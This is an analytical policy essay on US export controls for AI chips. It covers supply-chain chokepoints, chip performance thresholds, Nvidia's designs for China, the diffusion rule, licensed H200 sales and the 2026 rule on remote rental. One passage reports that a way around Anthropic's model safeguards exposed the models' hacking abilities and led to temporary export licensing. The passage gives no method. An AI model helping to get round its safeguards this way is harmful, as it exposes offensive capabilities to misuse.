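Fabrication, the making of the processor itself, depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which has about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Controlling fabrication is therefore a good way to exclude a rival, but fabrication has not been the bottleneck for American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four main US designers used only about 11 per cent of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into products such as phones and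 personal computers, whose makers AI companies could outbid.

High-bandwidth memory is scarce. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it, and all three have effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC dominates this stage as well. A shortage of packaging capacity held back production in late 2024 and early 2025 but eased during 2025 as TSMC expanded, so packaging capacity seems easier to add than memory or lithography machines.

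The finished chips go into data centres, where the United States has most of the capacity and a few large cloud companies rent much of it out. The United States is much weaker in the middle of the supply chain. TSMC now makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America* reports that all of those chips still cross the Pacific for packaging, and that nobody makes high-bandwidth memory in the United States. The premise that a state can withhold compute "with its allies" therefore depends heavily on the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

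### When each control takes effect

A control on rented compute works fastest, because a cloud company can close a customer's account in a day. But it fails easily if the customer can find a provider the rules don't cover.

A control on finished chips takes longer to have an effect, because the chips a rival already has keep working. The effect grows as other countries build larger clusters. If the compute used in frontier training runs doubles every six months, a cluster just big enough for a frontier run today will have a sixteenth of the compute needed for one two years from now.

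Controls on memory limit the AI chips a rival can make at home, but stockpiles delay the effect. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US controls restricted the trade. The usual version of the H100 has five working stacks, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, so 7 million would be enough for 1.4 million H100s, going by number alone. The controls then closed off most of the Chinese market, and US chip designers bought nearly all the world's supply in the second half of 2025.

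Controls on new lithography machines take the longest to work, because existing machines keep producing chips for years, but they probably also last the longest, because the machines are hard to copy. A ban on servicing would act sooner by depriving the machines already in China of spare parts and technicians.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would combine the two for immersion DUV machines, the best of the older deep ultraviolet machines. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) reports that the bill would cover new sales and support for machines already delivered, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

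ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of its own machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). The article, published in a Chinese state newspaper, also reports that ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China. Both the company and the newspaper have reasons to oppose the bill, but the argument is plausible because a Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to help a local supplier fix an inferior machine.

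| Control on | When it takes effect | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Within days | Providers outside the rules |
| Finished chips | Over one to three years, as frontier clusters grow | Enough comparable chips made at home |
| High-bandwidth memory | When stockpiles run out | Memory made at home |
| Servicing of machines | Probably within months or a few years | Local parts and technicians |
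| New machines | After several years | Machines made at home, for EUV perhaps around 2030 |

The controls work better together. A ban on finished chips gives the rival a reason to make its own, and restrictions on memory and machines slow that effort. A government that could choose only one would have to decide whether it expected AI to matter most in the next two years or the next ten.

### What better algorithms change

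If algorithms keep improving, a rival will need fewer chips to get the same result. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and the rest from better algorithms.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish an "access effect", in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", in which each developer gets more performance for the same money. Because the largest owners of compute benefit too, they reach each new level first and stay ahead while older abilities spread to others.

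Suppose one developer has five times as much compute as another, both use the same algorithms, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance tenfold each year. The smaller developer can match the larger one's present model after about eight months, which is how long algorithms improving at that rate take to cut the compute needed fivefold. By then the larger developer has used the same improvements to move ahead. Under these assumptions the lag stays at about eight months, and it would be shorter if both developers were also adding chips.

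By the same arithmetic, to delay a rival by two years, the leader needs a hundred times as much compute as the rival if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and nine times as much if it improves threefold.

The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models in the same family and estimates four- to fivefold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. At sixtyfold a year, a developer with a fifth of a rival's compute would be less than five months behind.

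Part of the disagreement concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models in order to measure what a model's own training compute achieves. Including them makes more sense for predicting how fast a rival can catch up, because distillation lets a follower benefit from compute that the leader paid for. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with about 3 per cent of its training compute.

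Some improvements may help large developers more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without various innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved little, and the saving did not depend on model size. The exception was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. That saving grew with scale. The switch and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data together accounted for 88 per cent of the progress they could explain, measured logarithmically.

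If that pattern holds at the frontier, a developer short of chips also benefits less from new ideas, and the controls have a stronger effect than the simple calculation suggests. But the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to 10²³, still well below the scale at which leading developers in both countries work. Chinese companies already use Transformers, so the result mainly shows that large developers gained most from a past invention.

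IAPS makes a simpler argument against the idea that efficiency makes chips unimportant. Algorithms have become more efficient for a decade, yet developers have bought more chips every year because they use the savings to train larger models and serve more people. Brookings has published the counterargument that scarcity forces Chinese companies to innovate, with DeepSeek as the usual example. IAPS replies that if scarcity were an advantage, companies would sell their chips and governments would tax chip imports. That is a good answer to the claim that a shortage helps overall, but engineers could still learn methods during a shortage that become more valuable once they have plenty of chips.

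The larger developer's advantage disappears where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s. More compute can barely improve on that, and the same may be true of some military tasks.

### Weapons that need few chips

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that US policy wrongly treats the compute behind a model as a measure of its danger. It gives two examples of military AI work that no plausible limit on data-centre chips would prevent. Ukraine's forces use models with millions of weights, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on small Nvidia processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. The second example is Zhousidun, a Chinese collection of images for training a program to locate the radar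 and missile components of American and allied destroyers.

These examples weaken the case for using chip controls to deny military uses of AI, but they do much less to weaken the case for using them to keep a general lead. They also do not cover every kind of military AI. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test in which British and American government institutes evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Differences in compute may explain only part of that gap, but large general models clearly matter more for breaking into networks than for recognising a ship.

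Gupta and Reddie want governments to define "AI weaponization" by intent, ability and effect, and to test models against that definition. They argue that without a clear statement of the harm, officials adjust compute limits to suit commercial and diplomatic interests. They think this is why the US government could approve exports of the H200 to China in December 2025 without first showing that the risk had fallen.

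That criticism is persuasive, but the remedy has the same problem that led governments to control inputs. The proposed definition includes any system that can "create an asymmetric advantage in conflict", which could cover scheduling software for supply trucks. American officials also cannot test the models inside a Chinese military laboratory. The proposed tests could help a government decide which harms justify a control, but it would still need something to withhold.

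### Uranium and oil

Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium. A country that wants a nuclear weapon must mine uranium and then enrich it, which is slow, expensive and measurable. An AI developer similarly needs chips and then a long training run. Governments have restricted nuclear materials for decades with export controls, inspections and serial numbers, and few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer.

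The comparison fails in several places:

- Uranium is radioactive, so border officials can detect it. A chip looks like any other electronics.
- Enriched uranium has a narrow set of uses, while a trained model has a great many.
- A bomb design is of little use without the material. A released model is useful at once to people who could never have trained it.
- A chip resembles a centrifuge more than it resembles uranium, because training does not use it up. Its owner can also rent it to someone in another country.
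- Physics largely fixes how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year.

The falling compute requirement matters most for policy because it means that a limit on chips can only delay a country's access to a given AI ability, whereas nuclear safeguards can keep a country from a bomb indefinitely. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and describe the purpose of limiting chips as influencing when a capability spreads and what others do to prepare in the meantime.

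IAPS prefers to compare compute with oil, which is a closer match in that oil is also used throughout the economy. It cites the 1941 US oil embargo on Japan as its example of successful control. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the embargo began, partly to protect its seizure of oil fields in South-East Asia. The embargo did deprive Japan of fuel, but it also suggests that a rival may not accept such a shortage peacefully.

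### How long control could last

*The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. It classes five as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. Six are difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips and chip factories to places where nobody tracks them. The other four are easy to reverse, such as a government's refusal to allow inspections.

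Timing matters because restricting a model's training is much easier than restricting its use. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and no known method would prove to another country that a developer had deleted every copy. Training may also become harder to monitor if developers learn to spread it over many small sites.

The paper advises governments to keep chip production concentrated, partly by restricting exports of chipmaking machines, and to encourage small customers to rent chips rather than buy them. Rented chips stay in large data centres where officials can find them. This advice suits a government that wants to supervise AI, but a government that wants to keep a lead over a rival would undermine that goal by renting chips to the rival's companies. Denying chips to a large country also gives it a reason to build a separate supply chain, which would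 make later supervision harder.

Ansari doubts that the technical tools for supervision will be ready in time. Meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common. Even on the fastest schedule, a programme begun today would finish in 2032. By then, China will have been making advanced chips with its EUV machine for two years if it meets the more cautious estimate.

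*The Closing Window* concludes that governments should act early, because nobody will know in advance which development will make restraint impossible. An unknown deadline is a reasonable argument for light precautions, such as keeping track of chips. It is a weaker argument for burdensome ones, because it would justify them equally well at any date.

### Controls on models

In June 2026 the US government briefly controlled trained models instead of chips. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to the company's own foreign employees. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the apparent trigger was a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their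 hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted listed organisations from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). At the end of the month the department dropped the requirement for both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks.

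A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration rescinded it before its main obligations took effect. The 2026 letter went further by restricting access to a model running on a company's own computers.

The episode suggests that the "medium" rating for excluding people from trained models averages two very different cases. A company that serves a model over a network can withdraw it within hours, but nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. US controls on encryption software failed in the 1990s for much the same reason, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000.

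Access to closed models also affects how well chip controls work. A Chinese developer that can query an American model millions of times can train its own model on the answers, and so needs much less of the compute that the controls restrict. To prevent this, American companies would have to identify their customers reliably, which Anthropic could not do at short notice in June.

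## Drawing the line and deciding who may buy chips

A government that wants to withhold compute has to specify which chips its control covers and who may not have them. If officials draw the line between chips badly, the manufacturer redesigns its product to fall just below it. The rival can also get chips through a company or country that officials left off the list of barred buyers. US officials have run into both problems since October 2022, and most of their later rules fix earlier ones.

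### How the rules rate a chip

The United States rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

- *M* is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions.
- *b* is the bit length of the numbers it multiplies.

The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Chipmakers count the same way, so their published speeds already include the 2 and need only be multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it does 624 trillion, which again gives 4,992. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest counts. Some advertised speeds are twice as high because they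 assume the chip can skip half the multiplications, but those doubled figures don't count under the rule.

A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimetres. The A100's processor silicon covers 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. This measure is meant to stop buyers from combining several smaller chips to get the performance of a restricted one. If an H100 were cut into eight equal pieces, each would have a TPP of only 1,979 but still have a density of 19.4.

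The thresholds for data-centre chips since October 2023 have two levels:

- A chip is under strict control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.
- A chip is under lighter control if its TPP is from 2,400 up to 4,800 and its density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A seller could ship a chip in the lighter group to China after notifying the bureau, unless officials objected. If an H100 were split into eight chips, all eight would fall under strict control. If it were split into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583 and escape the controls, but a developer would then have to buy and connect ten times as many chips.

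| Chip | Trillion operations a second, 8-bit | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Density | Under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Strict control |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Strict control |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Strict control |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below both levels |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | Strict control |

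The H200 has the same ratings as the H100 because the two chips differ only in their memory. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the 2,400 threshold, and its rating is 1.3 per cent under it.

### How Nvidia designed around the limits

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100's links run at exactly 600, so officials evidently chose that threshold to cover it. Including link speed was sensible because a large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while smaller jobs can run on slower links.

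The controls covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to get below just one. The H800, which it made for China, matched the H100's arithmetic speed, but its links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

The effect of slower links depends on the software. Suppose that in each training step an H100 computes for 70 milliseconds and then exchanges data for 30. On an H800 the exchange takes 67.5 milliseconds, so the step takes 137.5 milliseconds instead of 100. But if engineers have the chips compute and exchange data at the same time, both finish the step in 70 milliseconds. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this kind of overlap when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

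In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test and adopted the current thresholds, which put the H800 under the same strict control as the H100. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that the new rules kept the China-wide licensing of 2022. The rules also affected some chips not sold for data centres. Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers.

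Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres, to stay below the 2023 thresholds. It uses the same silicon as the H100 with most of the arithmetic units switched off, which lowers both TPP and density. The thresholds did not limit links or memory, so Nvidia kept the links at 900 gigabytes a second and gave the chip memory that delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100.

Fast memory can matter more than fast arithmetic for running models. To produce one token for one user, a chip has to read every weight the model uses. If the model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, the H20 can produce at most 57 tokens a second and the H100 at most 48. The H100 is much faster when many users send requests at once, because a chip can then read each weight once and use it for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more. Even so, the H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic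 speed but is much more than 15 per cent as useful for running models.

Officials restricted memory exports in December 2024, at first to target China's own chips rather than the H20. Huawei and other Chinese designers needed high-bandwidth memory, and most of it came from South Korea. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the rule, which added eight entries to the list of controlled goods and revised eight others, covering this memory, chipmaking equipment, and related software and technology. The rule also extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods. US law claims authority over some foreign products if their makers use American technology or equipment, so a US rule can stop Samsung from shipping memory to China.

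The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) also sets its memory threshold as a density, covering any stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of the generation used in the H100 delivers about 819 gigabytes a second from a little over 100 square millimetres, or roughly 7 per square millimetre, which is too far above the threshold for a small design change to bring it under. But the control applied only to memory sold separately, not to memory already attached to a finished processor, and the H20 remained legal to sell.

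In April 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. The bureau had dropped link speed from its test in 2023, and the letter brought it back. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use.

When a published threshold covers only one or two quantities, a manufacturer can design a chip that gives up performance on those and improves whatever the rule leaves out. Adding more quantities makes this harder, and a letter about a particular chip stops it almost completely, but then neither seller nor buyer can plan. The H20 has 47 per cent of the A100's TPP but under 7 per cent of the B200's, so a fixed threshold also becomes a little stricter with every new generation of chips. This suits a government that wants the widest possible lead, but it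 also keeps adding to the pressure to relax the threshold.

### Four policies on buyers

Since 2022 US officials have adopted four policies on who may have the chips, and parts of three of them are in force together.

| Policy | Reasoning | Main terms | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | The lead is worth more than the sales | Licence needed, with refusal presumed, for China and for companies headquartered there | In force for Blackwell and other top chips |
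| Country tiers and caps | Chips leak through third countries, and access can be exchanged for security promises | Free for close allies, capped for most countries, denied to China | Never enforced, formally ended in November 2026 |
| Sale of weaker or older chips | Chinese developers who can buy American chips will stay dependent on them | A share of revenue for the US government: 15 per cent for the H20, 25 per cent for the H200 | Licences possible, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
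| Limits on remote access | Renting a chip gives the same compute as owning it | Licence needed for data centres abroad that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Denial is the oldest of the four and the easiest to explain. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called America's best chips "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Under denial, officials do not have to predict how a Chinese buyer will use a chip or trust the buyer's promises.

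The value of denying China advanced chips depends on how fast AI will advance. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, traces the current dispute in Washington to disagreement over whether AI that builds its own successors would give the leading country a decisive lead or have more gradual effects. Anthropic and others who expect a decisive lead want the tightest controls now, while the American advantage in compute is large. They add that if such AI is dangerous enough that its development must be slowed, the United States can safely slow its own developers only if China slows too.

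Denial also has to cover chips that Chinese companies design themselves and order from a foreign factory. In 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found silicon made by TSMC, which was barred from supplying Huawei. A factory often cannot tell what a piece of silicon is for, because a packaging company may later join several pieces into one large processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires factories to presume that any advanced logic chip is a strictly controlled data-centre chip. The presumption is lifted if an approved designer ordered the chip, or if the factory or an approved packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 54 billion in the A100.

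### Country tiers and caps

By the end of 2024, officials were worried about chips that left the United States legally and reached Chinese users through third countries. In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could buy freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo could not buy at all. Each remaining country was limited to a total of about 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, equal to some 50,000 H100s.

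Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those who accept security conditions. The caps made these conditions attractive, because a company that met them could install up to about 320,000 H100s in a single capped country by the end of 2027, over six times the national allowance. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count against the cap.

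The AI Diffusion Rule would have been better at finding leaks than a list of forbidden buyers, because officials would have had to examine every large cluster outside the closest allies. But to cover Malaysia, it also treated Poland and Switzerland as risks, and it would have put an American limit on the computing capacity of dozens of friendly countries. Industry and partner countries protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the obligations were to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

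The administration took eighteen months to write the replacement it had promised. In the meantime, according to AsiaOne, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies were using. Whatever the faults of the caps, leaving them unenforced without a replacement was worse than enforcing them, both for those who wanted to deny China the chips and for those who wanted an orderly trade.

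### Selling chips to keep China dependent

The case for selling China weaker chips starts from the view that China will build AI with or without American hardware. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, Nvidia's own software, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. As long as they can buy from Nvidia, few will switch. Huawei then has fewer customers, less money for research and less feedback for improving its products. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the idea was to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

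The argument applies Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's feedback between users and developers to a rival. When Chinese companies have to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, they start that feedback for Huawei rather than sustaining it for Nvidia.

The government acted on this argument twice. In July 2025 it reversed its April decision and promised licences for the H20, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export-control statute forbids fees for licences. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, in return for a 25 per cent share. This time the government collected its share as an import tariff, since the chips come from Taiwan and have to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China.

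The H200 decision went much further than the H20 decision. Nvidia had weakened the H20 to fit the rules, while the H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and more than three times the strict threshold. It has 44 per cent of the B200's TPP, so a buyer can match one B200 with between two and three H200s, though they take up more space and use more electricity. In effect the government had gone back to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned in 2022, under which it was enough to stay a generation or two ahead.

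The January 2026 rule that carried out the H200 decision set a second, higher threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second, but the B200 fails both tests. The memory limit, the first published for a finished processor, also excludes chips with modest arithmetic but very fast memory.

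The conditions for a licence, as printed in the Federal Register, tried to protect American buyers as well as security:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from customers in the United States or take factory capacity away from chips made for them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers for use at home.
- The buyer must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.
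- Military users remain excluded, and every shipment needs testing before it leaves the United States.

The limit of one half is less strict than it looks. It allows China to buy half as many H200s as American customers do, and a rival with half as much of everything would be far closer to the United States than China is now. The United States keeps its lead because its companies also buy large numbers of Blackwell chips, which China cannot buy.

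Revenue is a weak reason for the policy. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, and a 25 per cent share of that is $600 million, less than 0.01 per cent of a federal budget of some $7 trillion. The chips matter more than the money, because at an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 H200s, which could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. Only dependence can therefore justify the policy.

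The argument that selling chips to China creates dependence works if Huawei could make more chips but lacks customers, because each Nvidia chip sold there then replaces a Huawei one. If factories and memory limit Huawei's output instead, Huawei sells everything it can make whether or not Nvidia sells in China, and each Nvidia chip adds to China's total. Supply is the more likely limit today, because controls on lithography machines and memory hold down Chinese production. Over ten years, a lack of customers becomes a more plausible limit, since investors decide whether to build factories by looking at future demand. The dependence argument is therefore strongest for the period in which export controls are weakest anyway, a point in its favour that critics tend to overlook.

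A harder problem is that dependence gives the seller leverage only if it can credibly threaten to stop selling, but the buyer will stay dependent only if it expects sales to continue. Chinese companies lost access to the A100 in 2022, the H800 in 2023 and the H20 in April 2025, then regained access to the H20 three months later. After that, no sensible buyer would plan on a steady supply. The Chinese government also restricts purchases for its own reasons, so continued sales don't depend on Washington alone. Chips also work for years after delivery, so a later cut-off would stop China's capacity from growing but wouldn't reduce it.

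Sales then stopped, although the licensing policy had not changed. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company's forecast included no licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H20 and H200. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia is no longer shipping them. Harvey Jones, the company's chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Whatever the reason, the halt is a problem for the dependence argument, because the policy needs years of reliable supply and produced less than one.

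Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known advocate of chip sales to China, has also become more guarded. He had lobbied Trump to allow direct sales and keep controls loose. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the world's AI should run on American technology, and that the United States should always get the best chips first and more of them than any other country. These principles are compatible only within limits, because the more chips China buys, the more dependent on American technology it may become, but the smaller the American advantage in compute will be.

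### Closing the rental market

A Chinese company barred from buying a chip can rent one in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how firms such as Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, filled data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

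In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The reasoning was natural at the time, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. But once governments wanted to withhold chips, it meant that a Chinese developer could not own an H100 but could legally train a model on ten thousand of them in Malaysia.

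Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese parent, wherever the company is located. The diffusion rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, and when the government then declined to enforce the diffusion rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that it did. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the requirement covers overseas subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, including China. A Chinese company's Malaysian branch therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian company.

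The rule of 16 November, in force since the 19th, deals with renting and has three main parts. It uses the term "super intelligence" semiconductors for the chips because an executive order had replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

The broadest part applies worldwide. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know it will supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several networked to work as one. A licence is also needed if the chips are already abroad and the operator later starts serving such customers above the threshold. The requirement still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

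The threshold equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. On the earlier assumptions, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers clusters far too small for frontier training. The same chips could generate about 13 million 1,000-token answers a day with a trillion-weight model, the volume of a medium-sized commercial service. The low threshold makes it hard to assemble a large cluster from small contracts. But it seems to leave one opening, because a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Those chips would be useless for a single large training run but adequate for serving customers.

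The second part requires a licence to send the chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, the five countries where officials see the highest risk of diversion. Officials can add others. The diffusion rule had capped chip exports to all but a short list of trusted countries. This rule instead singles out a few suspect countries and leaves most others alone, which makes it much easier for allies to accept. The obvious way around it is to build the next data centre in a sixth country, though the worldwide control on renting would still apply there. The rule also includes a warning that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements.

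The third part tightens the presumption about foreign-made chips. Designers that are based in places that need a licence for AI chips, or have a parent company there, now have fewer ways to show that their product is not restricted. This mainly affects Chinese designers who order from TSMC.

Data centres that already supplied significant compute to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This wording is a consequence of the 2009 opinion. Morrison Foerster call the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", and a government would struggle to punish operators for something it had told them was not an export. It can still refuse them more chips, but that is a serious threat only to companies that want to expand.

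The exemptions are as important as the requirements:

- Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the licence for the five named countries if the seller files reports. As the rule is written, this does not release them from the separate control on supplying Chinese customers.
- Commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows each user, are exempt from the control on renting.
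- Chips inside the United States are outside the rule, because it covers exports and movements abroad. A Chinese company renting from a data centre in Virginia is still not receiving an export.

The recommender exemption will be difficult to police. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops large language models. The same chips can do both jobs, and a data centre operator would have to inspect a customer's programs to know which job the chips were doing. Governments began controlling inputs because they could not reliably control uses, but this exemption depends on controlling uses.

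The rule gives the government a new power to approve or refuse the rentals, but it does not forbid them. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, the same standard it applies to the H200, so an administration that wanted to sell compute to China could license a great deal of it.

The rule also formally abolished the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. It kept worldwide jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American technology and restored the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggest that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres.

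### After the November rule

The Commerce Department normally drafts chip rules and sends them to other departments for comment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council instead wrote the remote access rule and directed Commerce to issue it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted until the White House forced it to act.

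The timing was partly due to a scandal. Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, while Megaspeed was under scrutiny for possible diversion. The company says it complies with US export law. Kate Koren, the former Commerce official, told Reuters that "the pendulum is swinging in the other direction", towards tighter controls. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reports that he returned on 23 November with Trump's approval. On the same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

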